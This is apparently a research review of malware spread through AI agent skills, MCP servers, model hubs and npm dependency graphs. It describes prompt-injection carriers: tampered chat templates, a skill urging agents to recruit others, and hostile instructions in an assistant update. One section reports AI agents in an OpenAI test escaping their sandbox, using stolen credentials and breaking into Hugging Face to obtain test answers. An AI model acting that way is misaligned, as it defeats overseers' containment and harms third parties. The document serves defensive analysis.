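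The package had about 1,500 downloads a week. Koi estimated that 300 organisations were affected. It assumed, perhaps reasonably but without measuring it, that one in five of those downloads represented an organisation actively using the server.

The server needed no exploit because its users had already given it permission to handle their email. It didn't look for publishing credentials or try to get into other packages.

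### Prompts, instruction files and plugins

Public cases are rarer for shared prompts and instruction files. In 2025, Noma Security showed that a shared agent on Prompt Hub, LangChain's prompt-sharing service, could pass its users' data through a stranger's server. Pillar Security showed that a shared rules file (an instruction file for a coding assistant) could contain instructions that a human reviewer wouldn't notice. Both were demonstrations by researchers, not attacks.

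An attack reached a plugin marketplace in July 2025, when someone got hostile instructions into an official release of Amazon's coding assistant for Visual Studio Code. The instructions were meant to make the assistant delete the user's files and cloud resources. Amazon said the attack failed because of an error in the attacker's code. The attacker didn't need to persuade anyone to install something new, because the instructions arrived in an update from a publisher that users already trusted. Zahn mentions a later case in which a tampered Claude Code extension planted a backdoor through the editor Cursor.

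Skills can also change an agent's instruction files. *From Automation to Infection (Part II)* (2026), by the malware-scanning service VirusTotal, describes a skill that presents itself as "the first AI religion" and a "benign memetic virus". Its installer adds reminders to those files, and the agent may keep following them after the user deletes the skill. This makes the text hard to remove from a machine but doesn't spread it to others.

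Some npm worms changed agents' settings to reach the next developer, but it is unclear how often this succeeded. StepSecurity listed three possible explanations for an attack that led GitHub to disable 73 Microsoft repositories. One was that a contributor had been reinfected by opening an infected project in an AI coding tool.

The small number of cases is only weak evidence that such attacks are rare. Koi could audit all of ClawHub at once, but nobody has a list of instruction files to audit in the same way.

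### How the cases fare against the four conditions

Others fetched all of these items except the demonstrations. The items travelled as whole files, so they arrived intact. The cases differ from worms, and from each other, in the remaining two conditions and in who did the copying.

| Case | What happened on arrival | Authority to publish | Who made the copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| ClawHavoc | Somebody had to follow an instruction to install the malware | The malware stole credentials and sent them to the attacker | The attacker, from about a dozen accounts |
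| Paperclip clones | An agent could follow the instructions and run the malware | The malware looked for npm, PyPI and GitHub credentials | The attacker |
| TrojanPony's fake skills | The malware ran when somebody installed or used the skill | The attacker obtained one developer's GitHub token | The attacker, and whoever made the forks |
| postmark-mcp | The code ran when an agent sent an email | None sought | Nobody; there was one package |
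| Amazon's assistant | The instructions failed to work | None sought | Nobody; Amazon's release carried the text to users |

The Paperclip clones are the clearest evidence that written instructions can meet the arrival condition in a real attack. When Zenity Labs ran the skills in a controlled setting, it saw the malware arrive and collect credentials. The malware also searched for the kinds of credentials that npm worms use to publish themselves, but it sent them to the attacker, and Zenity Labs describes no code that would have used them to publish another skill. Zenity Labs warns that copied instructions may survive in other repositories and skill lists, but those would be copies that people and services made of a popular skill.

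The attackers may have had little reason to write a worm. According to VPN Central, ClawHub let any GitHub account more than a week old publish at the time of ClawHavoc, so an attacker could upload hundreds of skills without stealing anyone's login. A stolen credential is more useful in npm because it gives access to packages that many projects already use and update. If skill registries restrict new accounts, or if a few skills become as widely used as the main npm packages, stolen accounts will become more useful there too.

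### The skill that asked agents to recruit

VirusTotal called a skill named wake-up a "semantic worm". The skill, which presents itself as a "collective consciousness" for AI agents, tells an agent to recruit other agents and tracks which agent recruited which. It also tells the agent to contact a server every four hours for new instructions.

In theory, this design means an agent doesn't need a credential to publish to a registry. It only has to recommend the skill, and many agents can send messages. Copying errors wouldn't matter much either. A recruited agent would presumably get the skill from its original source, so the wording of the invitation could change many times without damaging the skill.

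The skill may fail to spread because an agent that reads its instructions ignores them as irrelevant to its user's task. Even if the agent passes them on, the next agent or its owner still has to install the skill. VirusTotal analysed the skill's instructions but did not report how agents responded to them. Experiments with self-copying instructions, such as AgentWorm, are better evidence of how agents respond.

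Based on its instructions to agents, the skill can fairly be called a worm, but there is no evidence that it ever spread from one agent to another. The skill records referrals, so its author may know how many agents joined, but VirusTotal gives no number. VirusTotal thinks the skill is probably an art project or a social experiment.

Janus and Simpson describe other skills that enlist agents in cryptocurrency schemes. The agents work for the skill's publisher without their owners' knowledge, but Janus and Simpson don't describe them recruiting more agents.

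### Twenty repositories and one stolen token

In November, the attacker behind TrojanPony used a stolen GitHub token to add the malware to 20 repositories belonging to one developer. One of these had about 3,300 stars, according to 自由時報's *AI Skills 暗藏木馬！駭客竊取憑證、487個GitHub儲存庫遭波及* (2026). The attacker also set up an automated job that sent secrets from the developer's build system to a Telegram chat. Faisal adds that the attacker tried to read the secrets of the developer's organisation.

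This is most of a worm's cycle. 自由時報 describes the attackers getting into other projects with credentials stolen through fake skills. If so, the developer was an earlier victim, and anyone infected through the 20 repositories would be a further generation. But these reports don't show that the malware did the copying. Faisal writes that "the group pushed" it into the repositories, and 自由時報 also attributes this step to the attackers. ThreatRoundup lists "propagation through stolen repository access" among the campaign's objectives, but that could equally describe a person using stolen tokens one at a time.

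The pattern of victims also suggests that a person directed the attack on the repositories. The campaign had targeted programmers for about four months, and many of them would have had GitHub tokens on their machines. Malware that automatically used every token it found should have reached the repositories of many unrelated developers, but the published accounts mention only one developer. A script may have changed all 20 repositories, but they had the same owner, so this would still be a single step from one victim to the next.

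Using stolen logins this way is common and not specific to skills. *Two GitHub Campaigns, One Weak Point* (Smith, 2026) reports two other campaigns that used developers' stolen credentials to get into their projects' automated workflows.

PolinRider, a malware campaign linked to North Korea, spreads automatically through developers' GitHub accounts. According to ThreatRoundup's *PolinRider Has Poisoned 7,600 GitHub Repos, and Ethereum Steers It* (2026), the malware uses an infected developer's GitHub access to alter their projects. Researchers have found it in at least 7,609 repositories under 2,330 accounts, and it hit 2,040 repositories between 27 October and 6 November. Its operators also found victims through fake job sites and other lures, so the total doesn't show how many infections came from earlier ones. PolinRider isn't a skill campaign, but it is strong evidence that TrojanPony's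 step from a stolen token to new repositories doesn't require a person.

### Who does the counting

Nearly all of these numbers come from companies that sell security products. Koi ends its ClawHavoc report by promoting its own skill scanner, and Snyk and Socket, which publish research on malicious packages, also run two of the three scanners that passed the TrojanPony skill. Such companies benefit when a threat looks large, which is a reason to distrust totals like 1.7 million more than the basic findings. Other evidence supports those findings. Vercel and GitHub removed the Paperclip clones after checking Zenity Labs' report, and several companies found the ClawHavoc skills.

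Adding the companies' findings together would count some skills twice, because at least two of the unusual skills Koi describes also appear in VirusTotal's report. Some samples also don't represent a registry as a whole. VirusTotal's *How Some Malicious AI Skills Hide Instructions from Reviewers* (2026) draws on 35,878 submitted skills, but people may submit a skill because it looks suspicious.

The same commercial incentive makes the lack of a confirmed worm somewhat more informative. A company that found a skill publishing copies of itself through its victims' accounts would have a strong reason to announce it, and VirusTotal was willing to use the word "worm" for a skill with no known recruits. But these researchers mostly see what is in the registry, so they may not be able to tell whether an account's owner published a malicious skill or a program did so using the owner's login.

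## Case reports from model and dataset hubs

Attackers have also put malware on Hugging Face, the best-known model hub, and on some of its rivals. In the documented cases, the attackers uploaded the copies themselves, as they did on the skill registries, and no malware copied itself from one account's models or datasets to another's. In the most unusual case, in July 2026, AI agents that had escaped from a test at OpenAI used other people's Hugging Face credentials and broke into the hub's own servers.

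### What a model repository holds

Besides the weights, a model repository usually holds a settings file that describes the model's structure and a chat template, which is a small program that turns a conversation into the exact text the model reads. Some repositories also include loader code, which the user's machine runs to build a model with an unusual design.

Some model files, including older PyTorch files, can run code when opened, although recent versions of PyTorch block this by default. Safetensors, a newer format, can't run code on opening, and its loader also rejects files with unexplained extra data. GGUF, which is popular with people who run models on their own computers, packs the weights, settings and chat template into one file. Opening a GGUF file doesn't run code either. But Düzgün (2026) explains in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*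 that the programs that open these files ignore any data that isn't part of the model, so an attacker can hide a whole program inside one. The hidden program does nothing until something else starts it.

Programs for running GGUF models restrict what a chat template can do, so the template normally can't reach the rest of the machine. It can still add hidden instructions to the user's conversation. Safetensors models have chat templates too, in a separate file, so a safe format for the weights doesn't remove this risk.

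Refusing to run loader code hasn't always protected users. In June 2026, the security company Pluto Security disclosed a flaw in Hugging Face's Transformers library that let a model's settings file run code even when the user had refused, according to SiliconANGLE's *Critical Hugging Face Transformers flaw ran attacker code* (2026). *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (2026), which measures how widely models on five hubs use loader code, is by its own account the first large-scale study of the practice.

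### The scan of 3.27 million repositories

On 26 November 2026, Düzgün scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face and found five malicious ones. They had 2,428 downloads between them by the next day.

Düzgün's five finds among 3.27 million repositories amount to about one in 655,000. Koi's first audit of ClawHub found that about one skill in eight was malicious, but the two rates aren't comparable because Koi looked for malicious skills of any kind, while all five of Düzgün's finds were GGUF files with a tampered template, a hidden program or both. Many of the 3.27 million repositories have no GGUF file, so the rate among those that do must be higher.

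Two accounts published the five models. One account hid a Windows trojan in two models that it advertised as uncensored. On the day of the scan, it changed their templates so that the models would ask users to run a command that started the trojan. The other account's three models targeted agents. If the user's message contained a certain phrase, the template added a fake system instruction to download and run a script. The Paperclip skills also relied on an agent following written instructions. Users could have read those skills before installing them, but few people would think to look for instructions inside a model file.

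Düzgün's headline mentions more than 2,400 victims, but the article notes that Hugging Face counts downloads, not people. Downloading was also harmless unless the user then ran the command, or typed the phrase while using an agent with access to the machine. There may therefore have been very few victims.

The scan could have missed other malicious models. A search for tampered GGUF files doesn't find malicious loader code, or older PyTorch files that run code when opened. Düzgün mentions EvilModel, a 2021 study that hid malware in a model's weights. A model can also learn harmful behaviour in training without containing any malware. The scan also counted only what was online that day, and the hub had already removed other malicious models.

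Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories by 29 November, according to KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026). KIberblick found that a file identical to one from these repositories was still available on another hub, Ollama, with 173 downloads. The account name was the same on both hubs, so the attacker probably uploaded both copies.

### The fake Qwen2 models

A search for GGUF files can miss a lot, as a campaign from the previous month shows. Antipov (2026) reports in *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену* that Pluto Security found 31 malicious repositories under seven Hugging Face accounts. The campaign began in September. The repositories were disguised as small test versions of Qwen2, Alibaba's family of free models, to attract people who run models on powerful servers. If a user allowed the loader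 code to run, it installed software that mined cryptocurrency for the attacker, and some versions also opened a backdoor. The most popular repository contained no model, and Hugging Face's automated checks didn't flag it.

If all 31 of the campaign's repositories had been online on 26 November and the scan had counted them, it would have found 36 malicious repositories instead of five. The rate would have risen sevenfold, but only to 11 per million.

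The fake models were downloaded over 32,000 times, including 28,412 downloads of a single repository. The researchers warn that this isn't a count of infected servers. The attacker's income is better evidence that some people ran the malware. Pluto Security estimates that the main wallet received about $5,000. Pluto Security also saw nine machines, probably all in one cluster, start mining at the same time and stop about six minutes later.

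After the first reports, Hugging Face and the Chinese hub ModelScope removed the accounts, but another 19 repositories appeared within days. When Antipov wrote, Hugging Face had blocked the most popular fake, but a copy was still online under another account. Antipov describes an attacker who kept coming back and mentions no code that published to the hub, although from outside the pattern could look like a worm moving between accounts.

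A fake OpenAI model left similar evidence in May 2026. The security company HiddenLayer found it among Hugging Face's top trending repositories, with over 200,000 downloads in a day. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) calls this number "likely artificially inflated". According to PrivacySavvy's *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo Delivers Malware, Gets 244K Downloads in Hours*, six repositories under a second account contained the same malicious loader. HiddenLayer interpreted the repositories' shared infrastructure as a sign of one coordinated operation.

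### Malware that an AI agent published

On 24 November, JFrog found credential-stealing models that an AI agent had apparently built, uploaded and tested. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) identifies the agent as ARTEX, an agent for offensive security work, running on OpenAI's GPT-5.4. JFrog doesn't know who was directing it.

The agent first published a fake version of a Llama model. Fourteen seconds later, the malware ran on the agent's own machine and posted the agent's keys to Hugging Face, which let JFrog identify the agent. Five hours later, the same account published a second model, and the hub gave no warning about this one. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories that day, and JFrog found no sign of a real victim. Only two of the repositories were models meant for other people, while nine were tests and two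 were for receiving stolen data.

This malware came closer to a worm than the other fake models because it published to the hub from the machine it infected. But it used a token the attacker had supplied, wrote only to the attacker's own repository, and uploaded stolen data rather than a copy of itself.

### The July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face

A worm that moves from account to account has to infect each publisher separately, but someone who controls the hub itself might not need to, because every user depends on the same servers. An early demonstration targeted a Hugging Face service that converts models to Safetensors by proposing changes to their repositories. According to *Some Models Pose Security Risk*, HiddenLayer showed that an attacker who impersonated this service could have replaced the models of users who trusted it.

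In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face's own servers during an OpenAI test of how well its models could attack software. OpenAI had turned off some of the models' usual safeguards. The agents were supposed to have no internet access, but they got online and targeted Hugging Face as a possible source of the test's solutions. They got in by uploading a malicious dataset, which Hugging Face's servers processed automatically, so the attack didn't depend on a user downloading it.

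The best evidence of what the agents reached comes from Hugging Face and OpenAI. Hugging Face published *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, before it knew whose agents were responsible, and a more detailed timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on 27 July. Schneier (2026) quotes the timeline's summary in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*. OpenAI published a technical report in August, after the security company CrowdStrike helped validate its key findings.

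| Part of Hugging Face | What the companies report | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Servers that process datasets | The agents ran code on 41 of them | OpenAI |
| Internal credentials | The agents obtained several kinds | Hugging Face, OpenAI |
| Hugging Face's private code | The agents downloaded four repositories | OpenAI |
| Customers' datasets | The agents accessed five, all apparently connected to the test | Schneier, quoting Hugging Face |
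| Public models, datasets and Spaces (hosted apps) | No evidence of tampering | Hugging Face |
| Software that Hugging Face publishes | Hugging Face checked it and found it clean | Hugging Face |

There is no evidence that the agents changed anything that users download from the hub, but they may have been able to. OpenAI writes that they had the equivalent of administrator access to one of Hugging Face's clusters (groups of servers that run together). Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* adds that they obtained write permissions, while Hugging Face found no unauthorised software change that shipped. The agents were after the answers to a test, so they had no obvious reason to alter anyone's model. An attacker with the same access who wanted to infect users might have behaved very differently.

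Hugging Face was reporting on its own security, and trackr.live's *The Hugging Face Breach Is a Dataset-Pipeline RCE Wearing an AI Costume* recommends treating the details as unconfirmed until someone outside the company has checked them. OpenAI's later report partly confirms Hugging Face's account. OpenAI had its own reputation to protect, but it could work from its own records, and it described a serious intrusion. OpenAI's report is weaker evidence that the public models were untouched, since only Hugging Face could check all of them.

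OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that some of the agents copied private evaluation data into a public dataset on the hub. This is compatible with Hugging Face's finding of no tampering if the agents changed only datasets that they controlled.

Schneier asks how the incident differs from the Morris worm, an early internet worm that also began as an experiment. One difference is that the Morris worm copied itself onto the machines it infected, while OpenAI's agents ran on OpenAI's systems and controlled other machines from there. The agents passed attack methods and stolen credentials to each other through an improvised message board inside OpenAI, and agents in separate tests then reproduced one of the attacks. This let the intrusion grow without a person directing it, but it spread among agents in OpenAI's tests, not from one Hugging Face user to the next.

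### The missing condition

These cases met the arrival condition in several ways. Loader code ran if the user allowed it, an agent could obey a tampered template, and Hugging Face's own servers processed the malicious dataset. People downloaded the fake models, though fewer than the inflated download counts suggest. The files arrived intact because users download them whole. A hidden program might not survive if somebody converted the model and published the result, because rebuilding a GGUF file can remove it without changing the weights.

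The malware failed one condition because it had no authority to publish under its victims' accounts. A stolen hub token with write access would give it that authority and let it change any repository the token covered. The number of people exposed would depend on whose token it was, since a large share of models descend from a few base models.

Such tokens aren't hard to find. On 10 July, one of OpenAI's agents found 14 Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset on the hub and confirmed that the accounts had write access. In May, according to OpenAI, agents in an unrelated experiment had found six exposed tokens and used them to create a repository. These agents had the write access that the malware in the other cases lacked, but they used it to get data and internet access, not to distribute copies of anything. After the July intrusion, Hugging Face advised all its users to replace their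 tokens as a precaution.

Malware already steals these tokens. The MemTensor malware looked for them, but its publishing code was for npm and PyPI. It isn't clear why no known malware has used a stolen token to spread through a model hub. Attackers may find it easier to open new accounts, as on ClawHub.

### Datasets

Very little has been published about malicious datasets. Düzgün's scan covered only model repositories, and none of these reports includes a similar count for datasets or describes a dataset that infected the computers of people who downloaded it.

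In the July intrusion, a dataset carried the attack, but the target was the hub's own processing system. Hugging Face says it has closed the routes the agents used to get in. Dataset repositories could once include a loading script that ran on the user's machine, according to trackr.live. Hugging Face has since restricted these scripts, which removes the most direct way for a dataset to run code when a user loads it.

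Other reports mention datasets only as storage. Satou's *js-logger-pack Operator Turns Hugging Face into a Malware CDN and Exfiltration Backend* (2026) describes npm malware that kept stolen data in private Hugging Face datasets. TechRepublic's *Hugging Face Repositories Abused in New Android Malware Campaign* (2026) reports that attackers also used the hub to host an Android trojan, which they spread through fake security apps. Neither case required anyone to load a malicious dataset or model.

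The lack of reported dataset worms is weaker evidence of safety than the lack of reported model worms, because researchers have at least searched every public model repository for one kind of malware.

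## Dependency graph studies of npm

Researchers estimate what a compromised package could reach by building dependency graphs from data that npm publishes. The worms since September 2025 infected far fewer packages than they could have reached according to these graphs, and moved mostly between packages that shared a publishing credential.

### The measures, on six imaginary packages

In this example, four people maintain six packages. The last two columns count both direct and indirect dependencies, so shop depends on colours even though colours isn't in its own dependency list.

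| Package | Uses directly | Maintainer | Packages that depend on it | Packages it depends on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| colours | nothing | Ana | 4 | 0 |
| log | colours | Ben | 3 | 1 |
| server | log | Ben | 2 | 2 |
| dates | nothing | Dee | 1 | 0 |
| shop | server, dates | Cai | 0 | 4 |
| blog | server | Dee | 0 | 3 |

Zimmermann, Staicu and colleagues (2019), in *Small World with High Risks*, define a package's reach as the set of all packages that depend on it, directly or through others. The package colours has a reach of four packages. Implicit trust covers the packages that a given package depends on, directly or through others. Someone who installs shop also gets server, log, colours and dates, and so implicitly trusts four packages besides shop itself. Both columns add up to ten because each pairing of a package with one it depends on is counted once in each column, so average reach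 and average implicit trust are equal.

Maintainer reach combines the reach of every package one account can publish, counting each dependent once. Ben's two packages have three dependents (server, shop and blog), so his reach is three. Dee's reach is one, because shop uses dates and nothing uses blog. The implicitly trusted maintainers of shop are Ana, Ben and Dee, since each can publish at least one package that is installed with it.

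*An Empirical Comparison of Dependency Network Evolution in Seven Software Packaging Ecosystems* (Decan, Mens and Grosjean, 2017) measures how concentrated dependencies are with the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality. The paper applies the coefficient to the number of dependents that each used package has, and rescales it to run from 0, when every package has the same number of dependents, to 1, when a single package has them all. In the example, server has two direct dependents, while colours, log and dates have one each. Three of the six pairs of packages differ by one dependent, so the average difference is 0.5. Dividing this by twice the average number of dependents (2 × 1.25) gives a coefficient of 0.2.

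Amplification is the number of transitive dependencies divided by the number of direct ones. Blog has one direct dependency and two transitive ones, so its amplification is 2. For shop it is 2/2, or 1. *How Deep Does Your Dependency Tree Go?* (Arafat, 2025) averages this ratio across packages, which gives 0.67 here if packages with no dependencies count as 0. Decan and colleagues also include direct dependencies in the numerator, and they divide the totals for the whole registry, which gives 10/5, or 2, for the same six packages. Ratios from different studies may therefore not be comparable.

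### The studies of 2019

The studies by Decan and colleagues and by Zimmermann and colleagues both appeared in final form in 2019 and used data from 2017 and 2018. They are now mainly of historical interest because npm has grown roughly sixfold since the later one.

Decan and colleagues took their data from libraries.io, a service that collects package descriptions from many registries. They linked each package to the dependencies its latest release needed to install and run. They left out dependencies needed only for development or testing, and about 250 joke packages made only to depend on as many others as possible.

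In January 2017, npm's Gini coefficient was 0.87, the highest of the seven registries. Among packages that others used, 6% received more than 80% of all direct dependencies. *Skills Are Not Islands* (Jia, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses the 0.87 as a benchmark for agent skills. Decan and colleagues also found that more than half of the npm packages that used others but had no dependents themselves had a dependency tree at least five levels deep.

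npm had already had an accidental test of what such links can carry. In March 2016 somebody removed left-pad, a package of a few lines, and more than 5,000 packages that depended on it directly or indirectly broke. This was over 2% of the registry. A malicious release would probably have reached fewer of them. A missing package breaks every installation that asks for it, but a bad new version arrives only where a project accepts new versions.

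Zimmermann and colleagues built their graph from npm's records up to April 2018. It had 676,539 packages, about 4.5 million links and 199,327 maintainers. Installing an average package meant implicitly trusting about 80 other packages and 40 maintainers. The five packages with the greatest reach each had between 134,774 and 166,086 dependents, or about a fifth to a quarter of npm. The paper reports an average reach of 230, but by its definitions this should equal the average number of packages trusted, which was 80. The two averages probably cover different sets of packages.

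The results for maintainers were more worrying. In 2018, 391 accounts could each reach more than 10,000 packages, up from 59 in 2015, and 20 accounts together could reach more than half of npm. Zimmermann and colleagues chose the 20 one at a time, each time adding the account that most extended the combined reach, so a different 20 might have reached even more. The same concentration could help defenders, because they estimated that vetting about 140 maintainers would halve the risk from compromised accounts.

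### Original Sin of npm

Robinson, Ikram and colleagues (2026), in *Original Sin of npm*, studied how known vulnerabilities, not malware, pass through dependencies. They randomly sampled 1.5 million of the nearly four million packages on npm in September 2023, then removed those that were no longer available or were only stubs, which left 1,077,946. They got each package's full dependency tree from Google's deps.dev service, including version numbers, which matter because a package may be vulnerable in one release and safe in the next. They found that 21.6% of the packages had at least one known vulnerability somewhere in their trees.

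Among packages affected by the most common vulnerabilities, the study found that dependencies are most numerous four to six levels down. It describes most packages as four to six levels deep, but the affected packages have unusually large dependency trees. Those affected by the single most common vulnerability have 812 dependencies on average, while 38.7% of the whole sample have none. A depth of four to six levels is therefore typical of packages with many dependencies, not of npm in general.

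Installing a package fetches its whole dependency tree, so a bad release six levels down arrives together with the direct dependencies, not after six generations of infection. The version rules at any level on the way might still exclude it.

Robinson and colleagues also report that 13.9% of the packages affected by the 20 most common vulnerabilities (20,963 of 150,486) account for half of the "network coverage". This conflicts with another passage in the paper, in which the most-used half of the dependencies covers 13.9% of the affected packages. The first version, from the paper's findings, fits the table better and probably means that a minority of packages with very large trees contain half of all the dependencies counted. Both versions describe concentration within an already affected group, and neither means that 13.9% of npm could infect the other half.

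The study's "propagation ratio" of 3.6 is easy to misread in a similar way. It seems to be 50 divided by 13.9, which is a share of coverage divided by a share of packages. The paper interprets it as each affected package influencing 3.6 others on average, but this division can't show that. Using 3.6 as a worm's reproduction number would be a particularly bad mistake, because the calculation doesn't involve one package infecting another.

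Slow updating prolongs exposure to a vulnerability but shortens or prevents exposure to a worm, because a worm's bad releases are new and usually disappear quickly. Half of the vulnerabilities took more than 59 months to get a fix, counting from the first vulnerable release, and many projects kept using old versions even after that. Robinson and colleagues advise developers to accept new minor versions automatically, but they also warn that very recent releases may not have had enough scrutiny, which matters more than the advice when the threat is a worm.

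### Comparing the graphs with the worms

In the earlier example of packages A to E, the worm got into E through its maintainer's credential, although E didn't depend on A. The real outbreaks spread in much the same way. StepSecurity found that the original Shai-Hulud added itself to the top 20 packages in each victim's account (Krebs on Security, 2025). A dependency can bring the worm to a new victim, but the stolen credential determines which packages get a bad version.

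ChainDrop's victims fit this account, since nearly all of them belonged to 14 namespaces, with an average of 29 packages in each. If the worm had only followed dependency links from keyv, its victims should have belonged to many more owners, because a popular package has dependents all over the registry. Sonatype's *Mini Shai-Hulud npm Attack*, which seems to describe the same outbreak based on its count of 2,225 versions, says the packages were republished through "trusted identities and workflows".

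The worm's first jump between owners probably followed a dependency. It reached another owner within minutes of the infected keyv's release, most likely because an automated build had installed that release. The published reports don't trace each later jump, so it is unclear how many followed a dependency of the package itself and how many came through an unrelated tool on the same machine.

*Shai-Hulud strikes again* reports that the Shai-Hulud 2.0 worm appeared in AsyncAPI's packages at 03:16 GMT, in PostHog's about 55 minutes later and in Postman's roughly an hour after that. The article attributes this sequence to interconnected dependency trees. But PostHog blamed the theft of its token on a malicious change to a repository, so at least the spread to PostHog probably didn't follow a dependency, even though the order looks like a chain.

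Shared build systems account for a smaller part of the total. *A Difference Without a Distinction* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) examined every npm malware advisory in GitHub's database from April 2023 to 27 September 2026. It counted only established packages, meaning those with several apparently clean releases at least a month before the attack, and found 1,654. For 46 of these (2.8%), the attackers published through the project's own automated release system. This share understates how much build systems matter, because a worm needs only one such release to start. Attackers started both the May 2026 wave and ChainDrop by misusing a project's automated processes.

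Santos-Grueiro defines a wave as at least three packages whose first malicious versions follow one another within 72 hours, and finds 17 waves that include all but 16 of the 1,654 packages. Not every wave was a worm, since a person with one stolen login can also infect many packages in an afternoon.

| What was counted | Packages |
|---|---|
| Within reach of each of the top 391 maintainers (2018) | Over 10,000 |
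| Within reach of each of the top five packages (2018) | Over 134,000 |
| Given a bad version by Shai-Hulud 2.0 | At least 796 |
| Given a bad version by ChainDrop | About 450 |
| Established packages attacked, April 2023 to September 2026 | 1,654 |

Datadog Security Labs counted 796 packages for Shai-Hulud 2.0, less than a tenth of the number that any one of those 391 maintainers could reach in 2018. The total number of established packages attacked in three and a half years equals about 0.04% of the number of packages on npm in September 2023.

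These comparisons make the graphs look less accurate than they were, because reach measures exposure while the worm reports count infections. In the 2018 attack on event-stream, the attacker took over one package, which had a reach of 5,466 by Zimmermann and colleagues' count. A fair test would need the number of packages that would have installed a bad version while it was available, but the worm reports give download totals.

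The number of packages each account can publish is more useful than reach for predicting how many packages a worm will infect. In 2018, maintainers averaged almost 4.5 packages each, though some accounts had over 100. ChainDrop's average of 29 per namespace is much higher. A namespace isn't the same as an account, but the gap suggests that large outbreaks depend on reaching a few prolific publishers.

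Amplification, the ratio of transitive to direct dependencies, has been a poor guide to where worms appear. Arafat examined 50 popular packages from each of ten registries and found a mean ratio of 24.70 for Maven, the main Java registry, against 4.32 for npm and 1.50 for PyPI. Yet the worms in the case reports spread through npm and sometimes PyPI, which suggests that long dependency trees are not the main thing a worm needs. The npm mean is also unreliable because a few packages with very high ratios raise it. Dividing the average number of transitive dependencies in the npm sample (52.8) by the average number of direct ones (30.9) gives only 1.7.

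### Pins, updates and credentials

A graph that links only package names treats every dependent as exposed to every new release. Many dependents aren't exposed because they pin the dependency, accepting only one exact version. Such a graph would have counted as exposed even the many projects whose version rules kept out ChainDrop's infected version of keyv.

*Pinning Is Futile* (2025) simulates malicious updates on a graph of about 1.57 million npm packages and counts a dependent as reachable only if it would accept the new version. Pinning only direct dependencies can still leave a project exposed through indirect ones. For example, if a package called shop pins its dependency server, server may still accept any new release of its own dependency, log. A lock file protects only the project that keeps it, because npm ignores a package's lock file when other people install that package. The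 paper proposes letting packages include lock files that apply when others install them, so that a maintainer's version choices would also protect downstream users.

How quickly projects update matters as much as their version rules. Santos-Grueiro reconstructed 41 malicious releases from 12 attacks that used stolen credentials, ten on npm and two on PyPI. The releases stayed online for a median of 3.1 hours. A dependency graph includes every project that would have accepted a malicious release, but those that installed nothing while it was online escaped. Build servers that install packages many times a day are much more likely to download a malicious release.

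Leaving out development tools is a more serious problem for studying worms than for studying vulnerabilities. Decan and colleagues excluded them, as did Zimmermann and colleagues in most of their analysis, because people who install a package don't automatically get the tools its developers used. But developers do install those tools, often on the machines where they keep publishing credentials. When Zimmermann and colleagues added direct development dependencies to measure the 2018 attack on eslint-scope, part of a code-checking tool, they put its reach at more than 100,000 packages. The average npm package has 30.9 direct dependencies in Arafat's sample, compared with 2.8 in Zimmermann and colleagues' study, because Arafat included development tools and chose popular packages.

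All of these graphs omit private code, such as a company's internal applications, which use public packages but don't appear in the public registry. *Pinning Is Futile* weights packages by their downloads, which captures some of this use, although repeated builds inflate download counts. Private projects mostly give a worm more to steal rather than more ways to spread.

The largest gap is that outsiders can't tell which accounts have usable credentials on a machine that a worm could reach. Maintainer reach counts everyone on npm's list of maintainers as a possible source of infection, so it can't predict how far a worm would spread from a given package.

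That list is also too short. Zimmermann and colleagues call their estimates a lower bound because people who can change a project's source code may get malicious code into a release without an npm login. The attackers behind ChainDrop and the MemTensor malware both got access through a GitHub account. Automated workflows have since made this route more important. Among npm packages that release regularly, Santos-Grueiro found signed records of an automated build for 51.4% of the popular ones and 25.9% of a random selection. For many of these projects, control of the repository or its workflow may be enough to publish, and a map of npm accounts would not show who has that control.

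## Dependency graph studies of skills and MCP servers

An npm package lists its dependencies in a file that any program can read. Skills have no such file, so graphing their dependencies means interpreting written instructions. Jia and colleagues did this in July 2026 for 1.43 million skills. Most depend on nothing else, but a minority bring in hundreds of packages that don't appear in their own text. Studies of MCP servers are more piecemeal and measure features such as shared libraries, changes between versions and users' settings.

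### Recovering dependencies from written instructions

Nearly every skill starts with a header that gives its name and description. More than a third of skills have dependencies, but only 1.40% of the headers have a field that could list them. The dependencies usually appear further down, in an installation command, a sentence that tells the agent to use another skill, or setup notes for an MCP server.

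Jia and colleagues wrote SkillDepAnalyzer, a program that collects these mentions and checks which ones are real dependencies. It counts any installation command as a dependency on the package. If the text only names a package, the program counts it only if a package with exactly that name exists and the surrounding words suggest that the skill needs it. To identify another skill, it compares names, repositories and paths, and accepts the best match if it is close enough. It leaves doubtful mentions out of the graph.

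The program then analyses in the same way each skill it has found, and looks up the packages' own dependencies. It stops when it returns to a skill it has already visited. It records external services but doesn't follow them further.

To test SkillDepAnalyzer, two researchers independently marked the dependencies in 500 skills. They agreed on 1,581 and settled 11 disagreements by discussion, which left 1,586. The program found 98% of these, and 92% of the dependencies it reported were correct. Its F1 score, which combines the two rates, was 0.95. A DeepSeek language model scored 0.52 on the same task. The best conventional tool scored 0.58 on packages and couldn't detect the other kinds of dependency. In a second test, on 100 skills with dependency chains three to five levels deep, SkillDepAnalyzer again scored 0.95.

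The program may be less precise on the full collection. The researchers chose the 500 skills to include many dependencies, and these skills averaged about three each. Nearly two thirds of all skills have none, which creates more chances for false alarms.

### What the skills depend on

The skills came from SkillsMP, an index of public skill files on GitHub. It listed 1,640,440 skills on 6 June 2026, and Jia and colleagues downloaded 1,434,046 of them.

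| What the skill uses directly | Skills | Share of all skills |
|---|---|---|
| Another skill | 127,891 | 8.92% |
| A software package | 221,925 | 15.48% |
| An external service | 319,013 | 22.25% |
| At least one of these | 524,802 | 36.60% |
| All three | 11,041 | 0.77% |

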